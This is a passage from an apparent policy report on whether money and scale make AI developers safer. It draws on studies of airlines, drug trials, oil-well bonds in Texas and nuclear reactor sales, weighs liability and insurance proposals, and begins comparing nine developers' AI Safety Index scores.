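Rose's sample contained 726 annual records and nearly 1,000 accidents, yet the main result was only borderline. With about five frontier developers, it would take 145 years to collect as many annual records. Airlines also count departures, so researchers can calculate accidents per flight. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, since a short question to a chatbot and a week of unsupervised work by an AI agent carry very different risks. Counts of reported incidents would have the same weakness as in aviation, where the most careful companies may report the most.

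A new aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves which tests a model must pass before release. The 737 MAX shows that certification can fail when a regulator relies too heavily on the manufacturer. The same risk applies to AI, because developers usually understand their models far better than any official does. But the FAA could at least ground every MAX in the United States until Boeing had corrected it, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded its parameters.

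Aviation also has permanent investigators, who can recover flight recorders and publish what went wrong. Their findings lead to changes at other companies as well as the one whose plane crashed. No AI regulator has a comparable record of investigations to learn from, and an AI system's failure may leave no wreckage and have no obvious time or place.

Most people who die in plane crashes are passengers or crew, so the industry's own customers and employees have a reason to demand safety. But passengers' caution fades quickly. After the DC-10 crash of 1989, a third of the people who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 avoided it for the first two weeks, but within eight weeks bookings were within 10% of their earlier level. Even airlines, which are expert buyers, could not judge the risks of the 737 MAX software that Boeing had played down. Customer pressure is likely to be even weaker in AI,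 where the worst harms could fall on people who are neither customers nor employees.

These differences affect how Rose's findings might apply to AI. If large airlines' safety depends little on profit because they can easily raise money, the best-funded AI developers may also be protected in a bad year. If the reason is instead that regulators watch large airlines closely, those developers may behave more like the smaller airlines, and their safety work could suffer when money is tight.

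## Drug companies: cash, competition and product quality

Drug companies' decisions are easier to study than airlines', because new drugs must be tested in stages and researchers can see which ones each company carried forward. With airlines, outsiders can count the accidents but can rarely see the decisions behind them. Two of the drug companies' decisions are relevant to whether money makes a firm careful: whether to keep testing a drug that looks doubtful, and how much to spend on manufacturing quality that buyers cannot see.

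### The minimum that every new drug must meet

In the United States, a company tests a new drug on animals and then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test it on people. Phase 1 trials are small and mainly check safety. Phase 2 trials use up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 trials may involve thousands, after which the company asks the FDA to approve the drug for sale. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, cite estimates that phase 1 costs about $30 million on average, phase 2 about $70 million and phase 3 about $310 million. They also cite an analysis of 9,704 projects from 2011 to 2020, in which 52% of the drugs entering phase 1 passed it, as did 29% of those entering phase 2, 58% of those entering phase 3 and 91% of those entering the final review. At those rates, only about 8% of the drugs that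 enter human trials reach the market.

These requirements apply to firms of every size. The FDA occasionally lets a drug skip a phase, but not because of how much money the firm has. Since 1984, makers of generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones, have only had to show that their copy is equivalent to the original. The requirements can also change. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA, has proposed a notification pathway for phase 1 trials, which would make it easier to start testing on people.

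### Which cancer drugs companies kept testing

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies brought into phase 1 between 1990 and 2002. They chose cancer partly because its trials can be compared by the share of patients whose tumours shrink. They classed a firm as "early stage" if its annual revenue was no more than $30 million in year-2000 dollars. These start-ups had no drug on the market and often only one in development. The median mature firm had revenue of about $13 billion. They then divided the start-ups into those with less than $30 million in cash and those with more.

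| | Mature firms | Start-ups with little cash | Start-ups with ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in phase 1 | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to phase 2 within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to phase 3 within three more years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
| Share of all phase 1 drugs that got this far | 16% | 13% | 2% |

The start-ups with ample cash were the most eager to begin phase 2, but only one in 31 of the drugs they took into it went on to phase 3, compared with one in four at the poorer start-ups and about one in three at the mature firms. Their drugs also worked less well. In phase 2 trials, tumours shrank in about 12% of patients for mature firms, 6% for start-ups as a whole and 4% for start-ups with ample cash.

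By the end of the study, 15% of the mature firms' drugs had reached the market, compared with 6% of the start-ups'. That comparison is less reliable because 42% of the start-ups' drugs were still in phase 2, against 19% of the mature firms'. Some of the drugs still in phase 2 may have succeeded later.

### Why a start-up with cash may not stop

Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern by what managers stand to lose. Let p be the chance that phase 2 succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial and A the amount the firm could recover by dropping the drug now. Shareholders should want the trial to go ahead if

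pX − I ≥ A.

The managers of a one-drug company also get a private benefit, b, from keeping the drug alive, so they go ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A.

The benefit, b, may be managers' jobs, or expertise that is worth little outside this project. Guedj and Scharfstein add that b could equally represent managers' excessive optimism about their own drug.

Suppose the drug would be worth $200 million and the trial costs $25 million. Stopping would recover $5 million, but the managers personally value continuing the project at $10 million. Shareholders would want at least a 15% chance of success, while the managers would accept 10%. If the chance is 12%, the trial loses $1 million on average and leaves shareholders $6 million worse off than stopping would. Managers with $25 million in the bank would still run it. Managers with no cash would have to ask investors for $25 million to fund a trial with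 an expected return of $24 million, and investors who understood the odds would refuse.

In this account, a shortage of money can make managers selective even when they lack good judgment. Senior managers at a mature firm can be selective even with plenty of cash, because they choose among many drugs and lose little by dropping any one of them.

### Other explanations and later tests

Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the start-ups were accepting worse odds in pursuit of bigger payoffs, which could have been rational. The start-ups' drugs were no more novel than the mature firms', and allowing for novelty and market size barely changed the results. The seven start-up drugs that reached the market averaged $13 million in first-year sales, compared with $100 million for the mature firms' drugs. But sales are a poor measure of how ambitious a drug project was, since large companies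 also have large sales forces.

Earlier researchers had suggested that large firms do better in phase 2 because they have learned how to run trials. Inexperience could explain why start-ups did worse than mature firms, but it does not obviously explain why the richer start-ups advanced so many more drugs than the poorer ones.

A harder problem is that cash was not distributed at random. Start-ups tend to raise money when investors are excited about the industry, and that excitement could also have encouraged weak projects. The evidence on what happened after phase 2 began is also weaker than the table suggests. When Guedj and Scharfstein used the whole follow-up period instead of applying time limits, drugs from the richer start-ups moved to phase 3 at a rate 65% below that of mature firms, and drugs from the poorer ones at a rate 55% below. The difference between richer and poorer start-ups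 in entering phase 2 remained large.

Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, studied an earlier decision, whether to begin human trials. Using 3,311 projects that began animal testing between 1980 and 1994, they estimated the lowest chance of success at which each type of firm would go ahead: 13% for established drug companies, 11% for older biotechnology firms and 3% for biotechnology firms founded after 1988. The difference between older and younger biotechnology firms could be due to chance, although it is in the direction Guedj and Scharfstein would expect. Despite their lower threshold, the younger firms took a smaller share of their drugs into trials than established companies did (30% against 57%), because their drugs were weaker to begin with.

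Arora and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the biotechnology firms were worse at research, their managers had bad incentives or misjudged the odds, or their products faced higher regulatory hurdles. The data cannot distinguish between them. Size itself mattered little. A large increase in the number of projects a firm was running (one standard deviation) raised an established company's estimated chance of success only from 22% to 23%.

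More recent work casts doubt on the idea that having many products is enough to make managers willing to drop one. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied how firms responded when trials took longer than planned, using more than 10,000 clinical trial projects from 1985 to 2019. Time already lost is no reason to continue, yet longer delays made firms less likely to drop a drug. A delay one standard deviation longer cut the chance of stopping by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 31%. To check that the delayed drugs were not simply better, they looked at delays caused by crowding at the hospitals running the trials and found a similar effect.

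The effect was just as strong at firms with more than ten drugs in development, and financial constraints did not explain it. It was about twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial. It was also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price.

Large companies can create the same problem through pay. Da Rin and colleagues examined 3,802 projects at 42 of the world's largest drug companies. The share of these companies that tied executives' pay to research goals, such as moving drugs into the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. Companies usually know more about their own drugs than about those they license from others, and managers can use that knowledge to protect weak projects. Where companies paid such bonuses, their own drugs did worse in phase 2 trials relative to licensed ones. The gap showed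 no clear trend before a company introduced the bonuses, but widened afterwards.

Together, these studies support the claim that managers with a personal stake in a project are slow to stop it. Ample cash probably makes this worse at a company with one product. A large portfolio may help, but less than Guedj and Scharfstein's results suggest on their own.

### Competition and recalls

Clinical trials establish whether a drug is safe and effective when the company makes it properly. The company separately decides how carefully to manufacture the drug afterwards, and patients and doctors can hardly observe that care.

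*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) tested whether competition affects product quality. It measured competition using the FDA's Orange Book, a list of approved drugs and their equivalents, and compared that measure with manufacturing recalls. The data covered 939 recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where Wowak teaches.

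Drugs that faced more competition had more recalls for severe defects, which could kill or injure patients and leave a company little choice about whether to act. But they had fewer recalls for minor defects, where managers have more discretion. A change in manufacturing quality alone should have moved both kinds in the same direction. Ball and colleagues argue that competition leads firms to relax their standards and makes them reluctant to announce problems they could keep quiet. Minor recalls, like the incidents that airlines report themselves, may therefore be a better measure of a firm's candour than of its product quality.

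Generic manufacturers have to reproduce the original drug, so they cannot save money by changing its design. Shah told Drug Discovery and Development that they can instead cut labour costs, hire less experienced staff, service their machines less often or buy cheaper ingredients.

The study shows an association, and drugs with many competitors may differ in other ways from drugs with few. It also measures competition, not wealth, so it does not show whether a richer firm under the same competitive pressure would have been more careful.

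### Why cheap injectable drugs ran short

In 2011 the FDA reported shortages of 251 drugs. About 73% were sterile injectables, which must be made without contamination, including cancer treatments, anaesthetics and the epinephrine that hospitals use in emergencies. *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013), by Woodcock and Wosinska, who both worked at the FDA, attributes 56% of that year's injectable shortages directly to quality failures at factories. *Drug shortages in Israel* uses the same figure.

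Woodcock and Wosinska, quoted in Policy & Medicine's *FDA Drug Shortages*, traced the failures to "the inability of the market to observe and reward quality". A hospital choosing between two approved versions of a drug cannot tell which factory is better run, so it buys the cheaper one. A manufacturer that spends more on maintenance therefore cannot charge more for its drug, and price competition leaves it with a thin margin.

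A made-up example shows why the margin matters. Suppose an upgrade costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance of a year-long shutdown from 20% to 5%. If the factory earns $2 million a year from a generic drug, the upgrade saves an average of $300,000 a year, so it is not worth buying. If the factory earns $100 million a year from a brand-name drug, the same upgrade saves an average of $15 million a year. A much larger, richer company making the generic drug would also save only $300,000 a year, unless a failure damaged the rest of its business.

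Woodcock and Wosinska's figures on spare capacity fit this reasoning. GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* reports that only 11 of 900 approvals for generic injectables (about 1%) included a backup factory, compared with almost 20% for brand-name injectables. When one manufacturer had to stop, there was often nowhere else to make the drug.

As FDA officials, Woodcock and Wosinska had an interest in this explanation, because some members of Congress blamed the agency itself for the shortages. Drug Channels' *The FDA Updates Its View of Drug Shortages* (2013) welcomed their attention to market failure but complained that they were blaming the buyers. Others have since found support for parts of their argument:

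- Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug Shortages* (2017) cites an industry survey in which compliance and quality problems were the most important single cause of shortages, though Pew's own research looked for several causes.
- *National and transnational drug shortages*, which compares public registers, shows that injectables make up a smaller share of shortages in Finland and other European countries than in the United States. This suggests that national markets matter and that the difficulty of making injectables is not the whole explanation, although the comparison did not include prices.
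- In *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Structural Causes of Drug Shortages in Korea*, people from hospitals and industry also said that thin margins weaken the incentive to keep producing essential drugs.

Much of this evidence shows where shortages occur and what people in the industry believe. It makes the link between thin margins and poor quality plausible, but it does not measure how much a higher margin would improve a factory.

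All these factories were supposed to meet the FDA's manufacturing standards, so a legal minimum did not solve the problem. Wosińska and Frank, in *Federal policies to address persistent generic drug shortages*, add that the FDA cannot enforce its standards strictly and that hospitals do not bear the full cost when a shortage harms patients. Strict enforcement is difficult partly because closing a bad factory can itself cause a shortage. Woodcock and Wosinska wanted the FDA to give buyers better information. Gaffney (2013), in *Woodcock Proposes Manufacturing 'Scorecard' to Promote Consumer Awareness of Quality*, compares the proposed scorecard to restaurant grades. Woodcock and Wosinska accepted that the scorecard would help only if buyers were willing to pay for a better grade.

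### How far AI developers resemble drug companies

An AI developer with a lot of investors' money and no other business resembles a start-up with one drug. Its managers would lose far more by giving up frontier development than the managers of Google or Meta, which have other sources of profit. If Guedj and Scharfstein are right, more cash would make such a developer slower to stop. The resemblance is weaker when the decision is about a single model, because a developer can withhold one and still sell its predecessor or train a successor. Guenzel and Liu's findings are a reason to doubt that the larger companies would stop readily either, especially if the executives who began a project are still in charge.

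Stopping a weak drug project usually serves shareholders, who lose money when managers persist, so closer control by investors could keep a start-up from wasting money on a poor drug. But a dangerous AI model may be very capable and very profitable, and then investors could want to release it as much as the managers do. Closer investor control might therefore do nothing for safety at an AI company.

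The two industries also put different people at risk. When a start-up pushes a poor drug into phase 2, its investors may lose money, and at most a few hundred patients may suffer harm or lose time they could have spent on a better treatment. Those patients have agreed to take part, their doctors watch for side effects, and the public is not exposed. Almost none of the richer start-ups' drugs reached phase 3 within the study's time limits. Guenzel and Liu found no statistically significant increase in harmful side effects from drugs that reached the market because a delay had made the firm persist. The approval system catches many of companies' mistakes before the drugs go on sale, though it does not improve their judgment. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, and the same overconfidence could affect hundreds of millions of people at once.

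The injectable shortages are relevant to precautions that an AI developer's customers cannot see. If customers choose a model on price and capability, as hospitals choose a drug on price, even a very rich developer gains little by spending more on safeguards against a catastrophe. A regulator could set minimum safeguards, but it might struggle to shut down a developer whose models hospitals, banks and government offices had come to depend on.

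## Oil producers and nuclear plants: liability, ownership and accidents

A company that would lose a great deal in a disaster has a financial reason to prevent one, and large companies usually have more to lose than small ones. The studies of airline profits could not test this directly, because a profitable airline may still own too little to pay for a serious crash. American oil production and nuclear power allow better tests. In the early 2000s, Texas made small oil producers face clean-up costs they could previously avoid through bankruptcy. At about the same time, utilities sold nearly half the country's nuclear reactors to companies that lost money whenever a reactor stopped.

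### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a firm treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to its assets.

Suppose a $30 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average it prevents $50 million of harm, so it is worth taking. A firm that can pay the full $10 billion saves $50 million in expected liability and takes the precaution. A firm with $1 billion saves only 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million, and skips it. The precaution pays for itself only if the firm has more than $6 billion. Extra assets strengthen the firm's incentive only up to $10 billion, the most it could owe.

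Limited assets also make firms too willing to start dangerous projects. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $100 million, but the firm with $1 billion in assets expects to pay only $10 million, so it would go ahead with a project that earned it $20 million. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

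These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court considered the $30 million precaution reasonable, a firm that took it would owe nothing after an accident. Taking it would save the firm 1% of its assets instead of 0.5%, so it would be worth the price for any firm with more than $3 billion in assets. But a negligence rule has this effect only if the court can tell which precautions the firm should have taken.

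Insurance could put more money at stake, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Full cover in this example would cost $100 million at a fair price, ten times what the firm with $1 billion expects to pay without insurance. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can check for the precaution, taking it cuts the premium to $50 million, so the firm spends $30 million to save $50 million. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the firm has no financial reason to take any care. It would then be less careful than it was without insurance, when it at least risked losing its own $1 billion.

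Shavell also considers making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly and threatening managers with prison. Another option is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude firms whose activities would do more good than harm.

### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

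When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep it from leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. If the operator has gone bankrupt, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state has to plug it. A small producer could therefore take a well's profits and leave taxpayers to pay for the clean-up.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or equivalent security. With a bond, an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer fails to clean up. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based their prices on a producer's finances and safety record, so a risky producer had to pay for some of its risk in advance.

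Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by comparing producers that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them. The comparison was possible because each Texas producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when they had to comply.

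The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, shows what percentage left the industry each year among firms that were producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm, by output | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
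| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule drove out many small firms and hardly any large ones. Neighbouring Louisiana had no similar jump in exits, so a national shock such as a fall in the oil price cannot explain the pattern. "Large" is relative here, since a firm with about $1 million in annual revenue ranked near the top fifth.

Other firms took over many of the small producers' wells. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For their best leases, the figure was 12.8%, compared with 3.9%. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some of the most expensive production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have been doing more harm than good.

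The number of wells orphaned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25% per lease across the industry and by about 33% among the smallest 80% of firms. Those smaller firms had been breaking the rules about three times as often per lease as the industry as a whole. The largest firms' violations did not change noticeably. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs at work, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

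The evidence on blowouts is the weakest, because Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms. The figures for violations and blowouts also compare the years before and after the law passed, so other industry changes could have contributed. The fall in orphan wells is more convincing because it was abrupt and came just as the rule finished taking effect.

These results support Shavell's theory. When small producers could no longer leave so much of the cost to the state, some became more careful and many of the worst left the industry. The rule made firms pay for more of their risk without making them richer, and the largest firms had apparently been paying for most of theirs already.

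### How large firms pass the danger on

The bonds were too small to solve the problem. West's *H.B. No. 2482*, a later bill to raise them, gives the existing rate as $2 per foot of well depth, or $10,000 for a 5,000-foot well. Plugging a well now typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 (NBER, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*). In the 2015 financial year, bonds from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what Texas spent on plugging (Environment Texas, *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas*, 2020). By April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*). Cowan puts the cost of dealing with them at a record $202 million (*Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, 2026).

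Large companies contribute to this by selling their old wells. Suppose a well will earn another $20,000 and then cost $100,000 to plug. A large company that must pay the full cost would lose $80,000 by keeping it. A small company that can lose at most $5,000 in bankruptcy would gain $15,000 by taking it for free. Both are better off if the small company takes the well, and the large company could even pay it to do so. The state then pays most of the plugging cost.

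Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-earning American oil and gas wells are especially likely to be sold, and to go to firms with lower revenue. After the sale, the wells produce about as much as similar unsold wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. The data cover four states, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). A large firm's good safety record may therefore depend partly on a smaller firm taking its most troublesome assets.

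### Nuclear reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

Until the late 1990s regulated utilities owned all of America's power reactors, and few owned more than one or two. Regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies, some of which built up large fleets. The new owners had to sell their power at market prices.

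Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to manage the reactors better. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested these views by comparing changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. It measured unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation.

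Safety did not get worse after the sales and seems to have improved on these measures, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also ran more, which could have created more opportunities for accidents. Hausman cites a study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that found generation rose by 10 percentage points.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs makes $480,000 a day, so a fault that shuts it for a month costs the owner more than $14 million before any repairs. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to lose from a shutdown. Maintenance that prevented shutdowns could also prevent accidents.

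Later work weakens the finding that safety improved. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data and methods of research that uses emergency shutdowns to measure safety. The estimated benefit of the sales became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant in data from before 2008 or when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The safest conclusion is that private ownership did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous. The sales changed who owned the reactors, how they earned money and how many each company ran at the same time, so any improvement cannot be credited to size.

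The incentive Hausman describes depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe reactor, and it may disappear when a plant is about to close, since its owner has few future profits to protect. Hausman also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, for which the owner's own losses are a poor guide. Dubin and Rothwell note in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed that an accident could cost a reactor's owner more than it cost the public, while Chernobyl showed how enormous the damage outside the plant could be. An owner has a strong reason to prevent an accident like Three Mile Island, but much less reason to spend extra on preventing one like Chernobyl.

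The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 partly addresses this with two layers of cover. Private insurance pays first, and then the owners of all licensed reactors share the cost, whichever reactor had the accident. Dubin and Rothwell argue that reactors would be safer if the owners of riskier ones paid more.

### Why even the largest AI developer has too little at stake

Suppose an AI system could do $1 trillion of harm, and the largest developer can lose at most $500 billion. A $3 billion precaution would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would prevent $5 billion of harm on average but save the developer only $2.5 billion under strict liability, so the developer would skip it. A start-up that can lose at most $10 billion would save just $50 million. The largest developer therefore has 50 times the start-up's incentive and would take many precautions that the start-up would not. But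 it would still skip equally effective precautions that cost between $2.5 billion and $5 billion, even though they would prevent more harm on average than they cost.

Some developers and their parent companies could lose more than $500 billion. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and market values in the trillions. But the harm could also be larger. Weil (2026) cites an estimate in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that could lose $2 trillion would bear at most an eighth of such a loss. If a catastrophe destroyed the legal system or killed everyone, nobody could collect damages.

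Having enough money at stake also doesn't guarantee care, as Boeing's crashes showed. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups. For the largest developers, Trout considers the race for customers and the temptation to rely on other firms' safety research bigger problems than being unable to pay damages.

The nuclear results apply best to failures that interrupt an AI developer's own business. A fault that takes a popular model offline costs its developer revenue, so a large developer has good reason to prevent it. But a model may keep earning money while it helps someone attack a third party. Hausman's point about plants nearing closure could also apply to a developer that expects to run out of money or lose to competitors, since such a developer has little future income to protect.

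### Proposals for liability and compulsory insurance

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model. If so, the risk from AI is passing to firms that cannot pay for the harm, as it does with oil wells.

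Strict liability does not increase the amount a developer can pay. In the $1 trillion example, a negligence rule would work better if the court knew about the $3 billion precaution and considered it reasonable, because the developer would avoid an expected liability of $5 billion by taking it. The case for strict liability therefore depends on courts being unable to judge what counts as careful AI development, which is plausible while so much of the evidence is secret and experts disagree about which safeguards work.

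Weil proposes that developers also be required to carry liability insurance. Some American lawmakers want private organisations to check developers' safety, but developers would usually choose and pay these organisations, giving the organisations a reason to be lenient. An insurer, by contrast, would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger. It could base premiums on a model's training compute, its test results and how people use it, and could reassess the developer before a major new training run.

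Little such cover exists for catastrophes. Trout expects current policies to pay for most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations, but they almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Even with multiple policies, a company appears able to buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Adding that to the $10 billion held by the start-up in the example would triple the money at stake. For the giant, it would raise the total from $500 billion to $520 billion. The precaution would then save the giant $2.6 billion instead of $2.5 billion, which is still less than it costs.

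Compulsory insurance would therefore put most of its pressure on smaller developers, as the bonds did in Texas, where oil production moved to larger firms with better records. The same change would make AI safer only if the largest developers are the more careful ones.

Trout still thinks insurance would be useful for the largest developers, provided the law limits it to catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, could pay for safety research that benefits all of them but none would fund alone. Trout would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because no outside money would be at risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

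The main objection is that insurers may be unable to tell which developers are careful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base this on insurance against cyberattacks. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Insurers mostly assessed customers with questionnaires and set premiums by revenue or industry, so companies with better security often got no discount. Competition for customers discouraged insurers from checking more thoroughly. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI developers to be even harder to assess, because AI's risks are more varied and there is less agreement about which safeguards work. Insurers might then help developers avoid lawsuits without making their systems safer.

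Weil replies that insurers do not need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe. They insured satellites before any had a record of failures, and reactors before any had melted down. They can charge more where the danger is unclear, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to evaluate. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would sell the insurance, but it only partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance makes firms more careful only if premiums fall when firms take precautions, but an insurer can set a profitable price without knowing which precautions matter.

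For losses too large to insure, Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as the owners of nuclear reactors do. This would make more money available for each claim and give developers a reason to watch one another, but it would not by itself increase what the developer at fault could lose. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls for the government to prepare to cover losses that the private market cannot absorb. That would help victims, but developers would have less reason to be careful if they expected taxpayers to cover their losses without charging them for the risk.

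Weil also suggests awarding punitive damages after near misses, when the developer can still pay. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, and the $3 billion precaution halves the chance of both. In the $1 trillion example, the developer avoids paying $500 billion of a catastrophe's cost. A $50 billion award after each near miss would make up for this, and the precaution would then save the developer the full $5 billion. Courts would have to identify near misses and estimate how bad they could have been, and developers would have good reason to dispute both.

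Developers can also try to reduce their liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If such an exemption were complete, a developer that skipped the $3 billion precaution would owe nothing for the resulting catastrophe, even if it could afford to pay the whole $1 trillion, unless a court considered the decision reckless.

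## Nine AI developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on how responsibly they build and release their models, so it provides more direct evidence than analogies with airlines, drug companies and oil producers. Larger developers tend to have better grades, as we would expect if scale and funding made them more careful. However, the strength of the pattern depends on how one measures size, and a single company has a large effect on it.

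### How the index works

The institute published the latest edition in July 2026, using evidence from before 3 June. Its staff collected facts on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold.
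- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers openness about models, incidents and lobbying.

Most of the evidence was public, including the companies' own documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, did not.

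Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six. The domains therefore count equally, so a plan to keep control of superhuman AI counts for no more than a record of sharing information. The highest overall grade was a C+.

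Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risks. One of them, Robert Trager, co-wrote some of the race models described earlier. These concerns could make every grade harsher, but they do not obviously favour large companies over small ones.

### Whether larger developers score better

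Compute is the best available measure of a developer's own size. The five developers with the most (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) are all in the index. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably had over 1 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, those two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, which leaves less than about 1.3 million for xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owned around 5 million. DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's compute. Meta's laboratory shares chips with the rest of the company, so its own total is unclear.

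Counting a parent company's wealth changes the ranking. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, each have a market value in the trillions of dollars. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion. China AI Map's *Valuation*, a page on a website that tracks Chinese developers, lists valuations of about $965 billion for Anthropic in May 2026, $65 billion for Z.ai and $45 billion for DeepSeek.

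Developers share a rank in the table where the estimates are too rough to separate them. The ranking is also based on the assumptions that OpenAI was worth about as much as Anthropic and that Mistral belongs with the smallest companies.

| Developer | Index score | Own compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Rank by own compute | Company whose value counts | Rank by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
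| Anthropic | 2.66 | Probably over 1 million | =3 | Anthropic | =4 |
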